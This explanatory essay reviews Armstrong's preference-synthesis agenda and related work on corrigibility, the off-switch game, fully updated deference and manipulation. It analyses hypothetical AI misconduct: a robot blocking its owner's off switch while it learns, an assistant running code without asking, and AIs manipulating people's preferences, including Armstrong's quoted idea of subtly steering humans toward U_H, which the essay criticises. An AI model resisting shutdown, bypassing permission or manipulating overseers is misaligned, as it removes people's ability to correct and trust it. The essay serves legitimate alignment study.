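The paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* rejects a similar argument about advanced AI, that a system must act as if it maximises expected utility or others will be able to exploit it. If avoiding exploitation doesn't require a utility function, the pressure on people may also be weaker than Armstrong expects. He also says that a sufficiently complicated utility function can represent almost any preferences, even a wish to be swayed by the order in which things happen. That's true, but such a function might do little more than describe what the person does, as with the chess player who wants to make exactly the moves she makes. The case for portability doesn't depend on either of Armstrong's claims.

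Armstrong says we construct U_H rather than discover it, because contradictory and incomplete preferences don't determine a single utility function. He noticed this when he ranked the Star Wars films. He was sure which was best and which was worst, but most of the order didn't exist in his head until he worked it out, and he thinks he would have produced a different order in another mood.

He also prefers an untidy result that stays close to the person's starting preferences over what they would want after reflecting until all their preferences agreed, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Very simple preferences agree with each other easily, so he fears that people would reach that state by losing things they value. He does correct errors of fact. If a man wants to date someone because he believes it will make him happy and respected, U_H includes happiness and respect, and counts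 against the relationship if his belief is wrong. But Armstrong accepts that a bigoted person will have a bigoted U_H.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks this is dangerous. If there are moral truths we haven't found yet, a procedure that locks in each person's present values could prevent us from ever acting on those truths. Many people also have terrible ideas about how to revise their own values. Armstrong replied that he'd defer to a compelling case for a particular moral theory but thinks such a case is very unlikely. He would give more weight to the ordinary preferences of people with bad meta-preferences. This is sensible, but someone has to decide whose meta-preferences are bad, and that person's values then affect everyone else's U_H.

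### Practical routes to an estimate

Armstrong admits that nobody could compute U_H exactly, because that would take a perfect model of someone's brain and unlimited computing power. But he argues that once we know we're looking for partial preferences, we can treat several ordinary kinds of data as evidence about them, though each kind requires its own assumption.

What people say is good evidence of what they think when they're likely to be honest about it. An anonymous answer about a tweet someone has just read is probably good evidence, while a politician's speech probably isn't. But even sincere answers can mislead if people invent reasons without noticing.

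We can learn from psychology how people in general process information. For example, people often imagine that a future would bring them lasting satisfaction when it wouldn't, and Armstrong wants to correct partial preferences for this error. This correction is easier to defend than correcting someone's attitude to risk, because how satisfied people are later is a question of fact.

Preferences at nearby times also help us estimate U_H, if we know how preferences change. The repeated kidney surveys showed that answers from a single session can be noisy. Armstrong suggests that averaging U_H over a period may make sense. If the period is too short, the average includes passing urges, and if it is too long, the person's values may have drifted or someone may have manipulated them.

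Armstrong also wants to use people's judgements of one another, since he thinks we model other people much as we model ourselves. If most people who know Alice's tastes say that she gave in to temptation, that is some evidence that she sees it that way too.

Finally, a much better brain scanner might show the mental symbols directly. In the meantime, Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute, researchers could ask people to note down what they're thinking and look for matching changes in the brain. This would test whether people have partial preferences, which the other routes assume. The procedure would have no input if the brain contained nothing that works like a weighted comparison.

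### Would a poor approximation be good enough?

Armstrong expects any real estimate to differ a lot from U_H, but he still thinks it would avoid terrible outcomes. For example, an AI that knows people dislike pain might consider ending all human contact, because other people sometimes hurt us. We can see at once that nearly everyone would hate this. Armstrong argues that a very intelligent AI would see it too, and that it's hard to imagine a failure that is obvious to us but not to the AI.

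A reader objected that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, because if engineers extract the utility function before giving it to the AI, the AI can't use its intelligence to improve it. Armstrong replied that he meant the AI would get the definition of U_H as its goal and use its intelligence to approximate it. The argument therefore depends on both a good definition and a way to make an AI aim at it, and he agreed that both require more research. The loneliness example shows only that the AI would understand the problem, which is the easier part.

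Even an AI with the right aim has to act on an estimate, and by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this effect in a wide range of simulated environments. As a program gets better at maximising an imperfect reward, its true performance often rises and then falls. The paper also derives a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses when maximising a stand-in for our real utility function does harm, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory at all.

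In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong argues that maximising an estimate works fine if the system accounts for all its knowledge and uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI can divide 100 units of effort between preventing pain and giving people company, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 50 each, for a total value of 14.1. An AI that ignores company spends everything on pain and achieves 10. An AI that assigns a 50 percent probability to company mattering maximises √pain + 0.5·√company. It spends 80 on pain and 20 on company and achieves 13.4, or 95 percent of the maximum.

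This depends on the square roots, which make the first few units of company worth far more than the last few units of pain prevention. If the AI wrongly assumed that every unit was worth the same, it would spend nothing on company even if it were 99 percent sure company mattered. Armstrong makes a related point in *When Goodharting is optimal*. He thinks we fear such results because we know something about our values that we haven't told the system, and that we should tell it.

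*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes that uncertainty solves the problem. Its author had once thought that Bayesian reasoning deals with the mildest form of the problem, in which the highest estimate is partly due to chance, but now thinks it doesn't fully deal even with that. Suppose the true values of many options and the errors in our estimates both follow bell curves centered on 0 with a variance of 1. An option that we estimate at 4 is then worth 2 on average, and an AI that knows both variances can correct for the difference. But if the variance of the errors is really 4, the option is worth only 0.8 on average, and the AI's corrected estimate of 2 is still more than twice that. An AI that searches harder will find more options that it overestimates in this way.

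The AI also has to consider a value possible before it can be unsure about it. If it assigns zero probability to people valuing companionship, it will devote no resources to it. Armstrong's advice can't fix this kind of omission, because we can't tell a system about a value that we've overlooked ourselves. His claim is therefore most convincing for outcomes that violate strong and familiar preferences, such as the wish not to be alone forever. A poor approximation could easily miss a subtler loss that people would mind only after living with it for years.

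### Extending concepts and checking the result

Wei Dai also questioned the step in which machine learning extends partial preferences to all possible worlds. He values conscious experiences that feel good, but he can't tell which physical systems have them, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could identify those systems. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, and said the problem was part of symbol grounding. But his method of grounding relies on associations from everyday life, which fail for systems whose consciousness is unclear.

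Armstrong's robot has a simpler version of the problem when purple objects arrive. It could ignore them, count a purple cube as partly a red one, or use two spare bins for objects in between. All three rules agree about red cubes and blue eggs, so the robot's existing preferences don't determine which rule to use. His example for people is a race of humans bred to want to be slaves, though they don't enjoy it. Our concept of slavery includes coercion, which is absent here. He suggests giving such situations a slightly negative value, so that an AI avoids them unless there's a good reason not to. This caution seems right, but it leaves open how to extend a person's preferences to these situations.

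Charlie Steiner, another writer on value learning, argues that once we've chosen the model and the procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. In his view, people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under a particular way of modelling them. Armstrong largely agrees, and says this is why he speaks of synthesising U_H rather than learning it. They differ mainly in how they'd explain this to other people.

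As a result, if engineers fix a utility function at the start and the extraction goes wrong, no later observation will contradict it. One reader pointed out that this differs from a false belief about the world, which will sooner or later lead an AI to make a wrong prediction that it can learn from. Armstrong proposes some partial checks, such as running the synthesis in complicated toy worlds and testing the finished function against a short list of criteria. We could also hold back some of a person's answers and see whether U_H predicts them. None of these checks would reveal a mistake in the assumption that the answers express what the person values.

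The most obvious way to check U_H is to show it to the person, but Armstrong expects people to reject almost anything a machine presents as what they really want. He suggests involving them in the construction. He even suggests that if we're confident U_H is safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change their U_H instead, since they would trust the AI less if they found out it had manipulated them. The reader is right, and once an AI has influenced someone to accept U_H, their agreement is also no longer evidence that U_H is correct.

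In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner also criticises the design, because he thinks Armstrong's categories and levels may repeat a mistake made in image recognition. Researchers there spent years building systems out of parts that people could understand, and then large networks with almost no such parts did better. But he doesn't think a large network trained only to predict people would work either, because it would tend to describe them in more detail than they use to describe themselves. For example, a person who wants to be "healthy" might be happy with artificial organs, but a system that interpreted this wish as keeping the person's organs in their present state would rule them out.

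Steiner trusts the meta-preferences least, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if anyone acted on them. In the bedtime example, a single wish the man had about himself was enough to change the answer. That wish was about something he knows well, but people have much less experience with questions about how to combine their values, and their answers to those questions could change everything else.

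### Whether preferences are the right material

All these critics accept that the aim is to represent what someone prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, rejects this aim. Besides raising the problem of values with no common measure, it argues that preferences don't capture the "thick" meaning of human values. The word "cruel", for example, both describes an act and condemns it. If we record only that someone prefers one act to another, we lose the reason. The paper also questions whether people or AI systems ought to maximise expected utility.

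Armstrong's procedure avoids part of this criticism. A partial preference belongs to a mental model, so the record includes the concepts the person was using, and we can see that she rejected the act because it was cruel. But adding the preferences into a single total loses these reasons. The total of 7.5 for midnight doesn't show that part of it comes from a promise, which his teammates could release him from. An AI that kept the table as well as the total could ask them whether they would.

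Some of what we want from an AI also doesn't naturally take the form of a ranking of outcomes. One reader gave the example of wanting an AI to let people correct it. Whether it does so depends on how it makes decisions. We can translate this into a utility function over outcomes, but that takes several steps, and each could introduce an error that a powerful system could exploit.

Most practical alignment work is further from these ideas than Armstrong was in 2019. The IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes value-alignment methods that rely on revealed preferences, though it notes that people's actions may not reflect what they desire (IEAI, 2026). Some of the preferences used in training now come from language models instead of people. Armstrong's procedure at least requires its users to say why they count something as a preference.

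### What Armstrong did next

Armstrong tried the synthesis on the imaginary robot, whose preferences and weights he made up, and by hand on his own opinions of the Star Wars films. When he ranked the films, he avoided circular preferences, favoured reasons he could defend in public, and hoped to show that one unpopular film wasn't bad. He wasn't sure that these were really meta-preferences, and wrote that if the category isn't clear, that part of the agenda needs improving.

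He later worked on the problem of the purple cubes. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI could extend a concept sensibly to new situations, for example when a system that recognises hot dogs sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Progress on this would help with the first step of the synthesis, for which he had hoped in 2019 that standard machine learning would be enough. It wouldn't help us find out how much weight a person gives to each preference.

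## Using the estimate to repair other alignment proposals

Armstrong hopes that U_H will be useful even if nobody gives it to an AI as a goal. Researchers have other ways of getting an AI to act as people want, such as having it follow instructions, copy people's choices, limit its side effects, or leave a human in charge of the off switch. All of these methods go wrong in some situations, and he thinks they would be easier to fix if we could say what they were supposed to approximate.

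### When the methods disagree

Armstrong warned in 2018 that people's statements, choices and regrets may stop agreeing in new situations. His warning also applies to a fourth method, which is to work out what people would conclude after very long reflection in ideal conditions. Suppose a woman's statements and regrets imply different values in a new situation. We trusted both because they usually agreed. To choose between them, we would have to know which better matches her values in that situation, and for that we need an account of what her values are.

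Each method also fails in familiar situations if we apply it naively. In 1919, some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so anyone who inferred their goals from their play would have got them wrong. Politicians and defendants often don't say what they want. People pay to be frightened at horror films, so fear doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong.

These failures rarely mislead us, because we know when to ignore each kind of evidence. Armstrong compares this to a town where the weather instruments go wrong only at weekends, and everyone knows not to read them then. But nobody can write down exactly when statements or choices are unreliable, and people disagree about it. For example, some economists deny that mental illness exists, so they treat as a preference what a psychiatrist would treat as a symptom.

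### Patches with a reason behind them

Designers could deal with each failure by adding an exception. Suppose an AI learns what people want from how they play games, and its designers tell it to ignore games in which someone has taken a bribe. It then watches a father lose at chess to his six-year-old daughter. There was no bribe, so it concludes that he wants to win but plays badly, and it offers him lessons. The designers can add an exception for parents, and later one for guests who let their host win. Armstrong worries that they will eventually run out of exceptions to add without necessarily having covered every case.

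With U_H in mind, the designers could say what the exceptions have in common. A choice reveals a preference only within the mental model that the person is using at the time. The AI assumed that the father was comparing winning with losing, when he was comparing a happy daughter with a disappointed one. An AI that has this explanation can deal with the guest too, without a separate rule. Armstrong explains other failures in the same way:

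| Failure | Exception without a reason | How the method departs from U_H |
|---|---|---|
| A witness lies about what he wants | Ignore what people say in court | His statement doesn't match his mental model |
| A player loses on purpose | Ignore games with bribes | His choice belongs to a different mental model from the one the observer assumed |
| Someone's values wander during centuries of reflection | Stop after a hundred years | The new values don't follow from combining the old preferences |

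(The exceptions in the middle column are illustrative.)

Knowing the reason doesn't tell the AI how to detect the failure. It still has to find out what the father is thinking about, and a liar will try to hide his thoughts. An alternative to both kinds of patch is to train a large neural network on thousands of examples of lies and thrown games. It might learn what the examples have in common without anyone naming it. That could easily be enough for the father and the guest. It is less promising where Armstrong expects the most trouble, because all the examples would come from situations where we already know the right answer. Several explanations would fit them, and nothing in particular would lead the network to learn the one we'd want in a new situation.

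Value drift is the hardest of the three failures to diagnose. Suppose a man who loves his friends spends a thousand simulated years reflecting alone and ends up caring only about mathematical proofs. If he gave up his friends because an argument persuaded him, and he had always wanted to follow good arguments, the change might be acceptable under U_H. It wouldn't be if he gave them up because he was lonely and proofs were the only thing to do. A fixed time limit doesn't distinguish these cases. But checking the change against U_H means judging it by the preferences he started with, so the check could also reject real moral progress if those preferences were bad enough. This is Wei Dai's objection to U_H in general.

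### Leaving the theory to wiser people

One proposal for idealised reflection puts a group of simulated people in a good environment and lets them work out what human values are. A reader of Armstrong's argument asked why we should expect the group's answer to be unrelated to human values, and how we could do any better ourselves. Another reader added that the simulated people could develop their own theory of what might go wrong, isolate parts of the process and examine them from outside, so they could prevent any failure we can foresee now.

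Armstrong calls this an "almost fully general counterargument", since we could use it to hand any problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He agrees that handing problems over is useful but doesn't think it is enough. He has thought of some possible failures himself, and he doesn't trust a group of other people to think of them before the process changes the group. A larger and more varied group would be less likely to miss something, but it would also create more social pressure, which is one way the process could fail. And if we can describe how the group might fail, "whatever the group concludes" can't be the definition of human values. A theory of values could help check the group's answer automatically.

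The second reader replied that this doesn't show why we are better placed than they would be. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now better than those on simulated people in the future, and that we agree more with our present values than with values we might later hold. He would therefore settle questions about values early and leave technical ones for later.

This division of labour is reasonable because the simulated people's values will lead them to look for their engineering mistakes, but if those values go wrong, they may not see anything to correct. The argument mainly supports working on the theory before starting the process, which both sides could accept. It doesn't show that we can produce a better theory than the simulated people could.

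### Low impact and the yellow light

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong argues that even a low-impact AI, one that changes very little besides what we asked it to change, would need to know at least something about our values to be safe. He imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. The first three turn on a green, a red and a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which.

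We would say that the AI has a low impact if the fourth output is the yellow light and not if it is the war. However, a utility function could give an enormous penalty if a yellow light comes on in that room during that hour, and be indifferent to everything else, including the war. This utility function is stupid, but an AI that aimed to have a low impact by every possible utility function would have to respect it. A less artificial example is a benevolent but very impatient utility function, for which even a short delay has a huge impact because people are suffering while the AI waits.

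We can't replace a utility function with a simple count of physical changes, because every action has irreversible effects, which spread outwards at up to the speed of light. Suppose a robot can carry a box across a room by a short route that breaks a vase, or by a longer route that breaks nothing but stirs up more air. If we count every displaced molecule equally, the longer route may have the larger impact. To get the right answer, we have to say that the vase matters and the air currents don't. Armstrong thinks that researchers often make this judgement without noticing, by building a test environment that contains vases but no air.

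Armstrong also thinks that this judgement is easier to specify than a full set of human values. People who disagree about politics, religion and morality can agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. The same short list of things to leave alone fits many different utility functions, so we can write it without deciding which one is right. But he expects this list to be much harder to produce than the rest of a low-impact AI. He says other researchers tend to agree with the formal argument but expect to add the list easily later.

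### Is the problem only formal?

A commenter on the post compared the yellow light to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works for every conceivable problem. Programmers often get decent results on the problems they have despite such theorems. The commenter argued that a capable AI would probably describe the world in natural concepts, and that a horror of yellow lights isn't a natural goal. Armstrong agreed that it isn't a reasonable utility function, and said that this was his point, since somebody has to define "reasonable". The commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not a belief that the chance of failure was below one in a billion.

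Much of this disagreement is about how much safety we need. If an AI learns from human language and behaviour, it will probably learn that people care about wars more than about coloured lights, without anyone having to write that down. But the AI has then learned a simplified account of human preferences, so the example supports both Armstrong's view that such an account is necessary and the commenter's view that it needn't be formal.

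Another reader rejected the formal argument itself, saying it confuses impact on utility with impact on attainable utility, which is how well someone could still achieve a goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a method that Alexander Turner and co-authors developed from this idea. The method counts an action as safe only if the action barely changes how achievable a broad set of other goals is. Suppose we score a thousand goals from 0 to 1 by how achievable they are. Turning on the yellow light lowers only the score for having no yellow light, from 1 to 0, so the average change is 0.001. A nuclear war that lowers 900 of the scores by 0.5 causes an average change of 0.45.

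This deals with the yellow light, because one strange goal among a thousand has little influence. But the result depends on which goals we include. If 950 of them concerned yellow lights at slightly different times, turning on the light would have an average impact of up to 0.95, while a war that took half a point from 45 of the other 50 would have an impact of only about 0.02. The result also depends on our choice to measure every goal from 0 to 1. Otherwise, a single goal with an enormous penalty could outweigh the rest. So the method still needs some judgement about which goals matter, but a crude one may be enough, as the rough kidney weights were enough to break ties.

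Armstrong makes the same argument about corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or switch it off. Suppose an AI never resists correction but always talks its programmers into the corrections it prefers. To rule this out, we have to distinguish informing people from manipulating them, which requires some view of how a person's mind may properly change. He thinks amplification also needs a simplified version of U_H. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and a new AI learns from the result. This works only if the person understands the assistants' answers, and Armstrong suspects that "understanding" is as hard to define without reference to preferences as "manipulation" is. The commenter who brought up the "no free lunch" theorems shared Armstrong's doubts about measures of impact, which seemed either to allow catastrophes or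 to forbid anything useful. The commenter did not share his doubts about corrigibility.

### The value of a veto

If we can't specify what an AI should leave alone, we could let it ask us. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors studied when an AI would want to ask. In the game, a robot wants what its owner wants but isn't sure whether she would like the result of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let her decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off.

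Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

If she always knows what is good for her, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and veto it otherwise. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains 3 points by waiting, so it has a reason to leave the off switch alone even without a rule about off switches.

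Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−10) = 7 − 10e.

If the owner is wrong 30 percent of the time, the expected value of waiting is 4. Waiting then has no advantage over acting at once, because the robot would also be wrong 30 percent of the time. In this game, the robot should wait only if its owner is wrong less often than it would be on its own. If it becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, it should stop waiting for anyone who is wrong more than 1 percent of the time.

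The result changes if people are more careful when more is at stake. Under noisy rationality, someone who errs 30 percent of the time when two options differ by 10 points would err about once in 4,800 decisions when they differ by 100. The robot should then act alone on small matters and ask about large ones, which is roughly what we would want from a human assistant.

In either case, the robot has to estimate what its owner wants and how often she is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that her behaviour alone determines neither. If the robot treats her unusual preferences as mistakes, it will overestimate how often she is wrong and see less reason to wait.

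### Obedience to a misunderstood person

Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and two co-authors examined this problem in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). They showed that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that always obeys. They then studied what happens when the robot has the wrong model of how reliable the person is or which features of an outcome the person cares about.

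For example, suppose a self-driving car assumes that its owner cares only about time, when she also hates left turns. She tells it to take an avenue that is slower than the highway but has no left turns. The car concludes that she has made a mistake and takes the highway. If she gives the same order every morning and the car is also estimating her reliability, it will conclude that she is very bad at choosing routes and become less likely to obey her. A car that simply obeyed her would have taken the avenue, even without understanding why she chose it.

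Milli and her co-authors also looked at ways for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. They suggest that robots decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience. The estimate of the owner's preferences would help the robot correct the owner's mistakes, but the robot shouldn't assume that every order that conflicts with the estimate is a mistake.

### Fully updated deference

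The robot in the off-switch game waits for the human's decision because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have pointed out that this reason for waiting weakens as the robot learns more, a difficulty they call the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*.

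Suppose the robot could study its owner for a month and find out for certain whether she would like the action. It would then act only if she would like it, and it would expect this to be worth 7 points without any veto. If she makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth only 6. By its own calculation, the robot should therefore prevent her from switching it off during the month, and then decide on its own whether to act.

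That is fine only if the robot is learning the right thing. Suppose it is certain that people want the universe full of office supplies, and is unsure only whether they want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Its programmers try to stop it, arguing that if it lets them, they will at least produce something in a colour they like. The robot can do better by asking for their favourite colour and then making paperclips. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask a question, but no reason to accept correction about what it is already sure of.

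Russell replied that the robot could be certain of something so absurd only if its designers had ruled out all the alternatives from the beginning. A sensible robot would start with a wide range of possible utility functions and act cautiously, asking permission as it learned. He also argued that a small error needn't matter. If the robot maximises a slightly wrong utility function and people still get 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they will probably be much better off than without the robot.

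Yudkowsky answered that the robot would stop deferring once it expected that more evidence wouldn't be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He thinks any learning rule we know how to write down would leave the robot's final estimate far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a robot we'd never need to switch off, but it still wouldn't let us switch it off if we wanted to.

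The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a robot could settle on a wrong utility function that no further evidence would correct. It could if it was wrong about how people make decisions. Each time the man with the video game stays up late, a robot that assumes noisy rationality becomes more confident that he wants to. Russell's wide range of utility functions doesn't prevent this unless the robot also considers a wide range of planners, and then behaviour may not be enough to show which combination of planner and utility function is right.

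The harm this would do depends on the kind of error. A robot that slightly misjudges how much its owner dislikes left turns will waste a minute of her time now and then, but one that leaves out something she values may do her a lot of harm. In the example of an AI that divides its effort between preventing pain and giving people company, the AI achieved 71 percent of the maximum even when it ignored company, because the two values were added together. It would have achieved nothing if a life without company had no value.

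The same problem limits what U_H can repair. Armstrong's procedure is a rule for learning what someone wants, and an AI that had the result as its goal would have no reason to let anyone correct a mistake in the procedure. If we want to be able to correct such mistakes, the AI must be willing to defer for some reason other than its uncertainty about U_H.

### When the robot knows something its owner doesn't

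The original off-switch game assumes that the owner knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

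| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old (1.0) | +3 | −5 |
| New (2.0) | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, users with the old system should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average. Users with the new system should agree, because the code is worth 2 to them on average. Half the users get 0 and half get 2, so the policy is worth 1 on average.

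But the assistant can do better by asking only about code for the new version and running code for the old version without asking. Running the old code is worth 1 on average, since at worst it fails harmlessly. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is for the new version. She agrees if she has the new system and refuses if she has the old one, which is worth 2.5 on average. The policy as a whole averages 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though she makes no mistakes and wants the same thing as the assistant.

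We might expect the assistant to ask more often if the user knew more, but the opposite can happen. In a second example, there are three equally likely systems (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code:

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, which is worth 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3. She can then infer from a question that the code is type B, which is useful because she can now tell version 1.0, where the code would crash, from 1.1, where it would work.

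The simple remedy is for the assistant to tell the user everything it has seen, when it can. She then knows at least as much as it does, so it loses nothing by always deferring to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited increase in what the assistant can tell her may make it defer less. This matters for any AI that knows far more than it could explain. Their model also assumes there is no penalty for asking. In the simpler game above, the robot would stop asking if each question took more than 3 points from its owner.

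Bypassing the user is the best policy only if the payoffs are right. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. If finding that code had run without her permission upset her enough to lower her payoff by more than 1.5 points each time it happened, she'd be better off with an assistant that always asked.

### Separate terms for deference and usefulness

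Nayebi's proposal gives the AI a reason to defer that doesn't depend on its uncertainty. Nayebi first proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can make an AI corrigible in every environment. For example, if ordinary rewards are positive and being switched off earns nothing, an AI that maximises reward will avoid the off switch. He replaces the single reward with five terms, in order of priority:

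1. Wait for the human's decision before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only things that are true.
4. Leave other goals as achievable as they were.
5. Do the task well.

The AI adds the terms up, but the weights ensure that it never pays to trade waiting for usefulness. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and the terms have weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting earns 43 points and acting without permission loses 43, a difference of 86. The last three terms together can change the total by at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85. The AI therefore waits, whatever it expects to gain by acting. (The weights are illustrative but satisfy Nayebi's conditions.)

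In the off-switch game, such a robot would wait even for an owner who was wrong half the time. Waiting would be worth 2 points to her, while acting at once would be worth 4. She would lose 2 points because the robot doesn't rely on its own estimate of her error rate. But learning more about her wouldn't weaken its reason to wait, which is an advantage over deference based on uncertainty.

But Nayebi also proves that a corrigible AI isn't necessarily a beneficial one. An AI that always waits does no good if its owner allows harmful actions. To guarantee that the owner doesn't lose on average, he has to assume that she switches the AI off whenever she should, given what she knows, and that switching it off is harmless on average. His results extend to AIs that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, and they limit the probability of violations if the terms are learned with small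 errors. No procedure can check in general whether an AI will stay corrigible after someone has tampered with it, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

Armstrong's question arises again in defining the terms. Someone has to choose the goals that the AI should leave achievable, and the AI has to learn from its training data what counts as true or harmless. Nayebi accepts this and describes the remaining difficulty as collecting good enough data. In the version for a single decision, the third term rewards the AI if every sentence it says is true. The AI could earn this reward and still mislead people, for example by mentioning only the advantages of what it wants to do, and ruling that out requires a definition of manipulation.

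### Testing for manipulation with regret

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI counts as overriding a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function.

Suppose a woman needs boots, and by her own preferences hiking boots are worth 10 to her and fashionable ones 4. If she buys the hiking boots because an advertisement shows that they are in stock, her regret is 0. If she buys the fashionable ones because an advertisement plays on her fear of looking old, her regret is 6. A system that learned only from sales would treat both advertisements as having helped her find what she wanted, because each led to a sale.

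Her behaviour after the second advertisement has three possible explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework. She may always have wanted fashionable boots if someone frightened her. The advertisement may have stopped her from thinking clearly but happened to lead her to what she wanted anyway. Or she may still want hiking boots and be acting against her preferences. The test gives the right answer only if the AI has settled on the last explanation, so the AI needs an estimate of her preferences that doesn't come from the manipulated behaviour. Armstrong defines U_H at one time, before the AI has had any influence, which helps here.

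Another test for manipulation doesn't need such an estimate. If customers buy the fashionable boots regardless of what they wanted when they came in, something has probably manipulated them. But to apply the test to one woman, we have to know what she would have bought if she had wanted something else, and her purchase doesn't show that.

The regret test also has the awkward consequence that leaving someone alone can count as overriding his preferences. The man with the video game gets a total of 1 from going to bed at midnight and 0 from playing until 1 a.m. If an AI leaves him alone, he plays until 1 a.m. and has a regret of 1, so by the definition the AI has overridden his preferences. If it locks the game at midnight, his regret is 0 and it hasn't. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the test has no natural starting point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts against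 the AI. They conclude from the work on obedience that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

They say that the framework lacks ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. We could add these to the man's reward function. If he loses 2 points when a machine decides his bedtime, a locked game at midnight gives him −1, and he is better off deciding for himself even though he stays up too late. An estimate such as U_H should include that preference, because it covers the kind of person he wants to be as well as what happens to him. Deciding whether to lock the game then requires measuring how much he minds, and an AI that underestimated this would lock it because it wrongly calculated that he would be better off.

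### Penalising changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and co-authors compare people's preferences under a recommender system with the preferences they would otherwise have had. A system that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to change its users' preferences, because some are easier to satisfy than others.

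One method trains a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it. The method then defines a range of safe changes, such as those that would happen without the recommender's influence, and trains the recommender to keep preference changes close to that range.

Suppose a woman now reads equally about cooking and politics, and without the system politics would grow to 60 percent of her reading. One recommender would raise it to 90 percent and gain 20 extra clicks a week. Another would raise it to 65 percent and gain 12. If the penalty is half a click for each percentage point above 60, the first scores 20 − 15 = 5 and the second 12 − 2.5 = 9.5, so the gentler one wins. (The numbers and this simple penalty are illustrative.)

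In Carroll and his co-authors' simulations, the model estimated users' preferences and their responses to new recommenders well. Recommenders trained to stay within the safe range avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The results are encouraging, but the users were simulated, and on a real platform nobody could check the model's estimates against users' true preferences. The natural change may also be a poor standard. The woman might have moved to angrier articles without any recommender, and a good cookery teacher would change her preferences a great deal.

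Carroll and other co-authors later developed a general framework for changing preferences, summarised in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). In this framework, a person's reward function is part of the situation that the AI can change, and existing methods favour the preferences people have at different moments. Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's preferences when they gave their demonstrations, training on human feedback uses their preferences when they look back, and recommenders use their preferences while scrolling.

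One way to avoid choosing between these moments is to require that a policy be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. This rule is extremely cautious. Doing nothing always satisfies it, but often few other policies do. Suppose a man likes opera slightly less than his usual music but would love it after ten evenings of listening. Those evenings are a loss by his present tastes, so the rule forbids an AI from suggesting them, however much he would enjoy opera later.

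Kanwal and Tran argue that AI will influence people's preferences whatever we do, and that we should set limits on how. One rule would limit how much the AI may increase the conflict between someone's immediate wants and longer-term commitments. Another would limit how strongly the person would object to what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. The second rule would allow the opera. On its own it would also allow a manipulation so thorough that the victim was glad of it, so they combine it with other requirements, including limits on manipulation. Their proposal is an untested sketch, and someone still has to decide where to set each limit.

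Requiring approval under every possible reward function has the same problem as requiring low impact under every utility function. What the AI does will nearly always conflict with some preference, so we need a way to decide which conflicts matter. The man may be glad for a friend to teach him to like opera but not want his phone to teach him to like being angry. Armstrong would look for that distinction in the man's meta-preferences, so the AI would need to know how he wants to change as well as what he wants now.

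## Testing an AI system against an estimated reward function

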